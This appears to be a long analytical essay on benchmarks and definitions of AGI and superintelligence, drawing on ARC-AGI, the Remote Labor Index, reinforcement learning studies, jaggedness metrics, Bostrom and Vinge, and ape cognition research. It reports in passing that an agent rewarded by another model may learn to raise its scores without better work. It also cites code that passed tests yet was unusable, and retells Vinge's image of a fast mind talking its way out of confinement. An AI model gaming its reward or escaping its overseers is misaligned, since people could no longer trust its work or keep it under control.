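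Two doubts remain about what the early and late scores mean. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, argues that the early models failed largely because they received the grid as 4,096 numbers, while people saw a picture. In a single trial on one level, Gemini 3.1 Pro made more than 200 moves without finishing when it had only the numbers, and needed 12 to 24 when it had an image. The late scores may partly reflect practice on imitation games, a risk identified in the foundation's paper that outsiders cannot rule out. Such practice is less likely to explain a perfect score, because the private games have unfamiliar rules. ARC Prize calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

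### An expert exam and a freelance job

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 questions that nearly a thousand specialists wrote for the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. One question asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. In early 2025 the best model scored 8 percent. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent with tools.

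The increase is real, but its cause is hard to identify. The organisers kept only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, which guaranteed a low first score. Those models also answered without tools, whereas a model with tools can search for a paper or run a calculation. About two fifths of the questions are mathematical, and many of those require a derivation that a model could not simply recall. Some of the official answers may also be wrong. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse found published evidence against about 29 percent of the chemistry and biology answers it examined. The exam measures whether a system can give a correct short answer to a specialist's question, by any mix of memory, search and reasoning.

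The Remote Labor Index tests whether an AI agent can finish a job. It contains 240 freelance projects, each with the client's brief and files. Half of the projects had taken a professional more than about 11 hours. Judges assess the agent's work as a reasonable client would. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on only 2.5 percent of projects. Common failures included files that would not open, videos far shorter than the brief required, and drawings of a house that changed shape from one view to the next. These failures had little to do with missing facts.

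Small differences in reliability have large effects on long projects. If a project takes fifty steps, and an agent gets each step right 98 percent of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will finish without error 36 percent of the time. At 99.5 percent per step, it will finish without error 78 percent of the time. Fable 5.2's score of 41.3 percent on the index in November 2026 is better evidence of increased capability than its exam score, because reaching it required agents to carry work through and notice their own errors. The index leaves out projects that require talking to the client, although talking to clients is a large part of much paid work.

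### What reinforcement learning adds

Much of the improvement since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning, and researchers disagree about whether it creates abilities or only draws out what pretraining already stored. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 2 percent of attempts, and reinforcement learning raises this to 80 percent. The trained model is forty times more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but the base model has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts, so by that standard it could already solve the problem.

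In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when given few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. This suggests that training made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve but narrowed the range of methods they tried. The base models were also already reasonably likely to produce the trained models' solutions. That same year, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a small mathematics model with random rewards. Its score on a standard test still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 with correct rewards, though the method failed with other families of models. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of that gain must have come from something already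 in the model.

Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied that pass@k counts lucky guesses. Some of the tests come from a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with a thousand attempts will sometimes reach the right number through bad reasoning. When they counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at every k they tried on that competition. Researchers at NVIDIA trained a small model for much longer than usual and on more kinds of problems, and it learned to solve some types of puzzles that the base model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it made.

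An experiment by Lifan Yuan and colleagues shows how this could happen. They taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for applying two of them in succession. The model could then combine three or more, which it had never practised. Training it to imitate correct solutions did not have this effect. In December 2025, Charlie Zhang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed a way to reconcile the findings. In their controlled tests, reinforcement learning extended what a model could do if pretraining had taught it the underlying skills and the practice problems were slightly too hard for it. On problems the model had already mastered, reinforcement learning only made it succeed more reliably.

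These experiments used small models with public weights. Nobody outside the leading companies can repeat the test on the base models behind Fable or Astra, because the companies do not release them. The ARC benchmarks offer indirect and mixed evidence. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, while the best reasoning models now score 98.5 percent. But in 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt reached 50 percent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with GPT-4o, a model without that reasoning training, by generating about 8,000 candidate programs per puzzle and keeping those that fitted the examples.

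The dispute matters less to the ten-year claim than it seems to. A system that needs 256 attempts, and someone else to recognise the right one, is too unreliable to count as capable. Training that raises its success rate from 2 to 80 percent makes it more capable, even if it learns no new method. It is still unclear how far such training can go, because a method that only selected among stored solutions would eventually run out of them. Yuan's result is a reason to doubt that limit, since known steps can be combined in far more ways than anyone has written down.

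### Learning after release

A person keeps learning for years after starting a job, but a model's weights normally stay fixed once the developer releases it. What the model learns during a task exists only in its context, the text it can take in at once, and is lost when the task ends unless software saves it. This is why GPT-5 scored 0 for storing long-term memories, and why the choice of harness could move Astra from 62.7 to 99.9 percent. Astra could learn a game from scratch, and most of the games take a person only a few minutes, but its score depended on how much of its own thinking it could keep from one move to the next.

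Notes and search make up for part of this. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize for the best paper of 2026 went to Alexis Fox and co-authors, who give a model a complete record of what it has seen and done and let it search that record by writing code. This works well for facts and past events, but it is less clearly a substitute for skill, since reading a violinist's diary does not give someone the ability to play.

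The alternative is to keep adjusting the weights. Test-time training does this briefly, by training the model further on the examples in the puzzle it is about to solve. It helped teams reach 53.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles in 2024. A year later, NVIDIA's team used it to win the ARC-AGI-2 competition with a small model that scored 24 percent. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts the cost at $0.20 per puzzle. Extending test-time training to months of work is harder, because training a neural network on new material tends to damage what it learned before. Developers avoid the problem by training a new version from time to time. Each new version can learn from millions of tasks at once, which no employee can do, but it usually won't know how a particular office handles its invoices.

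### Checkable and open-ended tasks

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, current models can automate a field when pretraining has covered it well and answers can be checked exactly. The paper concludes that AI reasoning is tied to knowledge and that human reasoning is not. The claim about humans is doubtful, given how much a chess master's skill depends on familiar positions. Later results also count partly against the claim about AI, because Astra mastered games designed so that knowledge of a field would not help. Success in those games can still be checked exactly, since a player either completes a level or does not.

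Checkable answers supply the reward for reinforcement learning and let an agent find its own mistakes while it works. For open-ended work, such as a report or a design, the reward has to come from people, who are slow, or from another model. An agent rewarded by another model may learn to raise its scores without doing better work.

Work that passes automatic tests can still fall short when people judge it. In 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that is now old, 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' automatic tests in 38 percent of cases, but none of it was usable as it stood. The code lacked documentation or tests of its own, or was poorly written, and METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix a typical passing solution.

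The past year's progress on the Remote Labor Index shows that open-ended work is not out of reach for AI. The best result is still well below the near-perfect scores on closed games, and the standard is only to match a professional's work on a brief that a client has already written. ARC Prize plans a harder test, ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require a new idea and not only the application of known ones. Faisal says ARC Prize aims to launch it in early 2027.

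## What it means to exceed any human mind

Claude Fable 5.2 matches a professional on 41 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Whether this puts it above or below the human level depends on which humans it is compared with. It is still well short of the specialist who did each project, but the projects come from many trades, and probably no freelancer could complete close to 41 percent of them alone.

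### Which humans

The lowest of the usual standards is the median person, and even that is ambiguous. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives a definition common in expert surveys: machines able to do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human". Taken literally, this is a low standard, because a typical human cannot fly an airliner or remove an appendix, but it is much higher if "typical human" means a typical pilot or surgeon.

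*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) avoids the ambiguity by comparing AI with adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, that means adults literate and fluent in English. Its scale, from Google DeepMind, has five levels above "No AI".

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems at this level in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs |
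| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers, image generators |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100 percent of humans | Stockfish (chess), AlphaFold (protein structure) |

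A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues expected the necessary share of tasks to be very high but probably not 100 percent, and did not specify a figure. They placed the ChatGPT of September 2023 at Level 1. They call a general system at Level 5 artificial superintelligence. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that this scale treats a system as either narrow or general, and proposed five levels of generality instead.

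Genewein and colleagues equate their own AGI, a system at the level of the median human, with Level 2. But the two standards differ, because the median translator is much harder to beat at translation than the median adult. The step from Level 4 to Level 5 is also large, even though it is only one percentage point. If a million people program for a living, 10,000 of them are above the 99th percentile, and a Level 5 system has to beat them all.

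Older definitions compare the machine with the best humans. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. His 2014 book defines it as one that far outdoes human thinking "in virtually all domains of interest". The 2014 wording doesn't specify which humans or whose interest, but the 1998 wording clearly means the best specialist in each field. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also uses top experts for one of its thresholds. Exceeding the best specialist in every field is a much higher standard than exceeding the best single person, who would do worse than a specialist at almost everything.

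Outperforming organised groups is a higher standard still. Bostrom did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, because they are not intellects and do worse than one brain at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation. He did not require a machine to beat such groups, but Genewein and colleagues do, on virtually all tasks. The system they describe must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and must finish perhaps ten times sooner. With 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 years of skilled work in about one year. Where extra people would only get in the way, the system has to beat the best individual instead.

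Forecasts of "AGI" can mean very different things. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* describes AGI as the ten most competent people one can think of, combined into one tireless worker. Such a system would already be more capable than any human, whereas an AGI that only matches the median person need not be.

### Three people and a machine

Suppose a doctor, a lawyer, a programmer and a machine each attempt many ordinary jobs of five kinds. The invented scores below are the percentages of jobs each completes to an acceptable standard.

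| Task | Doctor | Lawyer | Programmer | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing an illness | 90 | 30 | 35 | 92 |
| Drafting a contract | 35 | 85 | 30 | 90 |
| Writing a program | 25 | 20 | 90 | 95 |
| Translating a letter | 40 | 60 | 50 | 93 |
| Negotiating a deal | 60 | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| **Average** | **50** | **57** | **51** | **88** |

The machine beats the median of the three people on every task, and its average is far above the lawyer's 57, the highest of any person. But it scores 70 at negotiating to the lawyer's 90, so it does not beat the best specialist on every task. If the three people work as a team and give each job to whoever does it best, they average 83. The machine's average is still higher, though members of a good team would also check each other's work, and the team might then overtake it.

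Beating each person singly is enough for the ten-year claim, which does not require the machine to beat every specialist or the team.

Nobody has such a table for all of humanity, but Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose something close to it in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They would test AI systems on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition, and give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. Beating the sample's highest score on every faculty would be a stronger test, but Burnell and colleagues note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The maximum depends heavily on who happens to take part, and a sample of 1,000 people has only about a 0.1 percent chance of including a one-in-a-million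 performer.

If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 10^20 would reach the 99th percentile on all of them. People who are good at one tend to be good at others, so it is less rare than that, but possibly nobody alive manages it. A machine at that level could therefore exceed every individual overall without being better than the best human at any one faculty.

### The objection from many dimensions

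Some critics think the comparison itself is badly formed. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has no single dimension. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, and no person could, but nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter than people. No one can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence either. Kelly thinks minds are bundles of many abilities, and that every design trades some of them against others. He expects machines to exceed people in many dimensions, but writes that "no one entity will do all we do better".

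In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence, as Legg and Hutter do, by the range of goals and environments in which a system succeeds. But there are very many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to sort them into types or decide how much each type should count. So if one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another formula that is about as plausible will give a very different number.

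Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. They think such a mistake proves only that the system has a blind spot, although on a single scale of intelligence it would seem to prove that the system is far below us. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes that as evidence that they lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also give little weight to high scores on IQ tests, because such scores may go along with wider abilities in people, but a machine can have one without the other.

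Another problem is which humans to compare AI with. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human" does not set a definite standard, since people differ in education, culture and access to tools. Even sympathetic writers have been vague about the quantity to be exceeded. In 2009 the philosopher David Chalmers said his argument about superintelligence needed only some quantity "G" connected with a set of cognitive capacities. The philosophy blog *Rationally Speaking* complained that year that he had specified neither the capacities nor the connection.

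Kelly's conclusion does not follow from his premise, however. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* replies to him directly with the example of a center fielder in baseball, who needs the separate skills of running, throwing, hitting and judging pitches. Every major-league center fielder is far better at the job than the post's author because he is better at each of these skills. A competitor who leads on every dimension comes out ahead however the dimensions are weighted. In the table, the machine leads the doctor and the programmer on all five tasks, so it ranks above both.

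A commenter on that post replied that people know what skills a center fielder needs but have no such list for intelligence. This is a fair limit on the argument, because a machine that wins on every listed task may lose on one that nobody thought to include. The claim that a machine exceeds any human mind is therefore relative to the list, and anyone who doubts it can propose another task and test the machine on it.

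Comparing the machine with the lawyer requires weighting the tasks, because each does better on at least one. If the other four tasks share the remaining weight equally, the lawyer overtakes the machine only when negotiating counts for more than about 69 percent. The lawyer is the better choice for someone hiring a negotiator, and the machine is better for someone who needs a bit of everything. The team overtakes the machine at 36 percent, so the machine's lead over the team is much less secure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that no score serves all purposes, but the result isn't arbitrary, because a stated purpose narrows the reasonable weights, and sometimes all of them give the same answer.

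The choice of tasks can matter more than how they are weighted. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, argues that AI might already have been ahead of any human by then if performance is averaged over every possible problem. Programs could estimate a speaker's face from the voice, or predict a person's age from an image of the retina, and no human can learn to do either efficiently. If someone combined all such programs into one agent, he writes, it would outperform any person on average, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" avoids this result by restricting the tasks to ones that matter to people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rightly call such restrictions anthropocentric, but a claim about exceeding humans at the things humans do has to be restricted in this way.

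Some minds are more general than others, even if none is perfectly general. *General intelligence* points out that humans can learn a far wider variety of things than chimpanzees. Kelly's point about trade-offs is also weaker than it seems. A general machine may well lose to a specialised one, but it only has to beat people to exceed any human mind, and one system can contain several specialised programs and choose among them.

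The rest of the objection is Chilson and Schwitzgebel's prediction that people will keep some advantages for as long as human and machine minds are built differently. If they are right, there may never be a machine that outperforms people at everything. The ten-year claim could still come true, as it does in the table.

### The jagged profile

O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traces the description of AI as "jagged" to a 2023 paper co-written by Ethan Mollick. The paper described a "jagged technological frontier" between tasks AI does easily and tasks that seem no harder but that AI can't do.

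People are jagged as well, since nobody is equally good at everything. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, therefore measure a model's unevenness against the human pattern. For each task they calculate:

z = (model's score − average human score) ÷ standard deviation of human scores

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. A z of 2 means the model scores two standard deviations above the average person, ahead of about 98 percent of people if the scores follow a bell curve. Morris and colleagues cap z at 3 in either direction so that one extreme score does not dominate the others. Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the model's own z-scores. It is zero when the model is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every task.

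The paper's worked example uses two Google models that are now old. On a mathematics competition with a maximum of 15 points, humans averaged 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, a z-score of 1.99. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, humans averaged 64.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 22.8, and the model scored 41 percent, a z-score of −1.02. Its jaggedness index was 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro had z-scores of 2.29 on the competition and 0.47 on the puzzles, and because it improved most on the puzzles, where its predecessor was weaker, the index fell to 0.91.

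A weakness of the method that matters for the ten-year claim is that both tests have a maximum score. Even a perfect model would reach only 2.50 on the competition and 1.57 on the puzzles, and any person with full marks would tie with it. Tests like these can show that a model has passed the average person, but not that it has passed the best one. The perfect model would also have a jaggedness index of 0.47, even though it could not improve its score on either test.

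Morris and colleagues treat a system's general level as a minimum, which it may exceed at some tasks. This is stricter than judging it by most tasks, which matters when a project needs several abilities. Suppose a project requires one job of each kind in the table, and success at one does not affect the chance of success at the others. Multiplying the scores gives the machine a 51 percent chance of completing the project, the team 37 percent and the lawyer alone about 3 percent. If the machine's negotiating score were 10 instead of 70, its average score would still be 76, but its chance of completing the project would fall to 7 percent.

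By the same arithmetic, raising the machine's negotiating score from 70 to 90 would lift its success on whole projects from 51 to 66 percent, while perfecting its programming would add less than 3 points. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Mollick borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a single problem that holds back an entire system. Such a problem can make it look as if AI will never do the job, but the whole system may jump ahead when developers fix it.

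Developers can also work around a weakness. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds, like having a model search documents to make up for poor memory, "capability contortions" and warns that they can create a brittle illusion of generality. The warning is sound when a workaround fails on unfamiliar cases, but one that still works on them counts towards capability.

A jagged profile also narrows the gap between AGI and a machine that exceeds every human. By the time a system's weakest abilities reach the level of an ordinary person, its other abilities may be far above anyone's. In the table, the machine would still average 86 if it scored only 60 in negotiation, the same as the doctor. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. Morris and colleagues think the unevenness will probably last, but say a sufficiently advanced system might train away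 its own weaknesses.

### Better tools and a rising human level

Better tools and education make people more capable, so the human level keeps rising. If a doctor uses an AI model to check each diagnosis, her score may rise from 90 to 95 and put her ahead of the model alone. Genewein and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, humans could in principle match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. No machine could then ever exceed what humans can do. To rule this out, they limit humans to the technology of 2010 and a period of ten years.

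Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition that lets people use every available tool. Under it, a system would be superintelligent if it did virtually as well alone as it did with a large group of humans. This "human obsolescence" test could be far harder to pass, because people might still contribute long after the system had surpassed each of them individually. They prefer their first definition, partly because the name "human obsolescence" could mislead. Even if people could add no more thinking, they would still have to decide which results were worth having.

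Which tools to allow when comparing AI with people depends on the purpose of the comparison. Morris and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a self-driving car is safe enough. The car should be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the real alternative. For AI systems, Burnell and colleagues would test the model together with its built-in tools, since the parts are increasingly hard to separate, and give people the same external tools as the AI. They admit that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

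A test of the ten-year claim can reasonably give the person books, a computer and a search engine, but not another AI that does the thinking. A doctor who beats an AI only with the help of a similar one has shown that she still adds something, which is important for her job, but not that her own mind is more capable than the AI.

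## Faster, more numerous or better in kind

Bostrom's 2014 book describes three forms of superintelligence, each a way a machine could outdo a person. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of the relevant chapter for an online reading group, describes a speed superintelligence as a mind that does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it is no better than people at what they already do well.

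Speed and numbers are differences of degree, because a person with more time, or a larger group of people, could produce the same work. Only quality could be a difference in kind, and even it may not always be one, because work that people can't do "in practice" includes work they would finish if they lived for five hundred years.

### What speed and numbers can do

A million copies of one AI system, each as able as a good researcher but ten times as fast, would do ten million person-years of work in a year. That is somewhat more than all the world's researchers do, whom UNESCO counted at about 8.9 million in 2018. But if a task would take one person 100 years and each step depends on the result of the step before, the million copies would still need ten years, because only one can usefully work at a time.

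Most projects contain both kinds of work. If communication between the copies costs nothing, then:

years needed = sequential work ÷ speed + divisible work ÷ (speed × copies)

Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law. For a project of 100,000 person-years, 20 of which must be done in sequence, the million copies need two years for the sequential part and less than four days for the rest. Another million copies would save about two days, while doubling the speed of each copy would save a year.

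*Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well. A person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. Groups benefit from members who know different things and approach a problem differently. The post argues that a single fast mind could try different approaches one after another, but this is true only if it can remember what it learned from each and set aside its old habits.

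The history of science suggests that adding more minds may not produce much more progress. A commenter on the post counted the advances in several lists of important discoveries, and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists grew by about as much, so total output hardly changed. He blamed poor organisation, since scientists can read only a tiny share of what others publish. Other commenters thought that earlier scientists had solved the easier problems, and one who had worked on graphene said each experiment had to be far harder than the last. The count is doubtful, because people who compile such lists may pick a similar number of discoveries from every period. A million copies of an AI might reduce the organisational problem by reading and organising one another's results much better than scientists do, but the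 remaining scientific problems would be just as hard for them.

A fast mind also has to wait for feedback from events it cannot speed up. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews research on human experts and finds that practice builds skill only where it brings good feedback. In a 1992 comparison of professions, weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants performed well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers did not. A mind running at ten times human speed could play ten times as many games of chess in a year, but it would have to wait as long as a human to learn whether a released prisoner had committed another crime.

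### Vinge's dog

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called a mind that is merely faster "weak superhumanity", but he did not think its effects would be weak. He imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does. A day for the jailers would give the prisoner about 2,700 years to plan, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually talk his way out.

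"Strong superhumanity" would take more than a faster mind. Vinge asked his readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to ..." It is hard to see how any amount of a dog's experience would lead it to algebra. Vinge added that the result might be different if someone rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

Bostrom distinguishes between direct and indirect reach. The three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach because each is best at different tasks. But he thinks each could eventually create the other two, so their indirect reach is the same. A fast human mind could spend its extra centuries working out how to build a better mind, but a fast dog could not. Speed can therefore lead to quality only in a mind already good enough to do the research.

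Vinge's example leaves open whether a machine could surpass people in the way people surpass dogs. The physicist David Deutsch thinks people have already crossed the only threshold there is.

### The advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones, all of which grow with more computing power. Most are differences of degree, but several could contribute to a difference in kind.

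**Input and output speed** is a difference of degree. A language model can take in several books in seconds, while a person would need a few weeks. People's narrow bandwidth may even have helped them. Genewein and colleagues cite the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who argues that because people can exchange so little information, they have to form compact abstractions to predict and explain things. A machine that can take in everything might never need such abstractions, or might form quite different ones. Training on human writing seems to give models many of our abstractions anyway, though it is unclear whether that is enough.

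**Processing speed** is also a difference of degree. More computing power can make each step of thought quicker or let more steps run at once. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom put electronic components at about ten million times the speed of neurons, and signals between components at about two million times the speed of signals between neurons. But one step of an AI's thought may need a vast number of component operations, so an AI wouldn't necessarily think ten million times as fast as a person.

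**Working memory** is the most likely of the six to become a difference in kind. People can think about only a few things at once, so even someone with a thousand pages of notes may never see a pattern that depends on considering thirty items together. A larger store of facts would not be a difference in kind, because people can look facts up.

**Moving between machines** is in itself a difference of degree. It lets a mind outlast its hardware, spread over several computers, or pause for a long space voyage. But it also lets a mind gain working memory by moving to a larger computer, perhaps while still running, whereas the skull limits the size of a brain.

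**Exact copying** multiplies workers, which is again a difference of degree, but it also saves learning time in a way human organisations can't. If a project takes a month to understand, a thousand new employees will spend about 83 person-years learning it, whereas a thousand copies of an agent that has already spent the month will all start with its memories. Developers can also save a copy before a risky attempt and restore it afterwards.

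**Sharing experience** could go further, because copies of the same model can pool both their records and the adjustments that training makes to their weights. If ten thousand copies each work for a year in a different job, training could in principle give one model ten thousand years of experience. A thousand specialties form almost half a million pairs, and few people know even two specialties well. A single mind that knew them all might notice connections that no team would, because in a team each half of the idea would be in a different person's head. A person given more time could match this only if they also stopped forgetting. Genewein and colleagues caution that records of someone else's actions may not be enough to learn how to make good decisions, since they can leave it unclear what caused what.

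Bostrom's chapter adds an advantage to this list. People have dedicated machinery for vision, which is why recognising a face takes no effort, but they must use slow, general reasoning for most modern work. Developers could give a digital mind dedicated machinery for computer code or chemistry. It might then see a flaw in a program as immediately as a person sees that a friend looks tired. This would be more than a difference of degree if it not only saved time but also let the mind use whole programs as the building blocks of larger thoughts.

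### How to test for a difference in kind

The basic test is to give people more time and see whether they catch up. Suppose a machine solves 95 percent of a set of hard problems, while people solve 20 percent in an hour, 35 percent in ten hours and 50 percent in a hundred. If every tenfold increase in time kept adding 15 points, people would reach 95 percent after 100,000 hours, or about fifty working years. The machine's lead would be very large but still one of degree. If people instead solved 20, 28, 30 and 30 percent as the time increased, more time would evidently not help them, and the lead would look like a difference in kind. Experimenters would need to repeat the test with larger teams and better reference books, because a shortage of either could also make the scores level off.

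A more specific test would vary the number of interacting parts. In 2005 the psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people who were used to reading statistical graphs to interpret effects that depended on several variables together. Accuracy fell between three variables and four, and with five they did no better than chance. People usually get around this limit by treating several parts as one, as a mechanic does with an engine. That works when the parts fall into fairly separate groups, but not when nearly everything affects everything else. Four parts can form 11 groups of two or more, while forty can form about a trillion. If a machine's lead kept growing with the number of parts, even when people had paper and plenty of time, its larger working memory would be giving it something that notes don't give people. No machine could check every group among four hundred parts, so it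 would also have to be good at finding the groups that matter.

Another test is whether the machine forms concepts that people cannot form unaided. The test should separate failing to discover an idea from being unable to learn it, since the first is much more common. A Roman engineer could not have invented the radio but could probably have learned to build one in a few years, because he mostly lacked knowledge. The machine should try to teach its concept, and people should try to use it on new problems. If they succeed, the machine was ahead in discovery. If good students with good teaching never manage it, the concept may be out of human reach, as written language seems to be for a dog. Such tests can begin with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, and with recent AI proofs in mathematics.

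Experimenters would have to be patient before deciding that nobody can explain a concept. Sotala retells the case of a firefighter who ordered his crew out of a house shortly before the floor collapsed. He could not explain the order and at first attributed it to extrasensory perception. A later interview revealed his reasons: the room was too hot for a small kitchen fire, too quiet for that much heat, and water had little effect on the flames. The fire was in a basement he did not know about. An AI's unexplained good decision may have equally ordinary reasons.

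The most demanding test is to find a problem that the machine solves and that people could not solve in any amount of time. No computer could pass this test as stated, because a person with endless paper and patience could do the computer's arithmetic by hand. But that person might need many lifetimes to produce a single word, and would not understand the answer any better for doing the arithmetic. A fairer version would give people a large but finite amount of time, such as a thousand expert careers, and require them to know why their answer was right.

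A machine could fail all these tests and still be impressive. A system that did a century of human research in a year would easily satisfy the ten-year claim, even if people could have done every piece of it themselves. The tests matter more for whether people could follow and check the machine's work.

### Toddlers and apes

Humans and chimpanzees are the best available example of minds that are built from similar parts but differ in kind. Their last common ancestor lived about six million years ago, and human brains are roughly three times as large as those of other great apes. Chimpanzees have had as much time as humans to discover mathematics but have not done so, and nothing suggests that a larger number of them would have.

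Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, looked for where the difference between human and ape minds begins. They tested 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but were years away from school, along with 106 chimpanzees at African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans at a centre in Indonesia. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. The physical tasks involved following hidden objects, comparing quantities and understanding causes. The social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what someone else saw or intended. If people simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have led by about as much on the social tasks as on the physical ones.

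| Percentage of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes and tools | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | **74** | **36** | **33** |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Reading others' gaze and intentions | 65 | 40 | 36 |

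The children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but the children scored twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that human children have a special ability to learn from other people, which gives them access to everything their culture has accumulated. They expect a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few of the abilities that distinguish people from other animals.

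Learning from a demonstration accounts for much of the gap in average social scores, which falls from 38 points to about 20 without it. The chimpanzees and children tied on the physical tasks overall, but each group did better on some of them. In one task, 74 percent of the chimpanzees managed to reach a reward with a stick, compared with 23 percent of the children. The children did better at tasks that required judging causes before touching anything, such as working out from a rattle which cup held the reward. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that the human speciality may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

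The comparison is also between toddlers and chimpanzees with an average age of ten. A tie at two and a half does not mean that adult humans and chimpanzees would tie, and it can't separate the effect of schooling from that of continued brain growth. The experimenters were all human, which might have put the apes at a disadvantage. Herrmann and colleagues found no sign of this when they measured shyness, since the children were more reserved than the apes. But they also mention that dogs, which people have bred to live with them, do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones, so part of a social score may reflect an animal's readiness to cooperate with people.

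Later results raise doubts about how much the tests measure. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* counts ten other primate species that have since taken all or part of the set. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 18 macaques and baboons and found, to their surprise, that the monkeys scored largely like the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for a bird whose brain weighs about 15 grams, compared with roughly 400 for a chimpanzee's. Either all these animals are about equally clever or the tasks are too easy to show their differences. If the tasks are too easy, the tie between children and chimpanzees is weak evidence about general intelligence. The gap in learning from others is harder to dismiss, because it appeared even on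 tests that may be too easy.

### Better brains or accumulated culture

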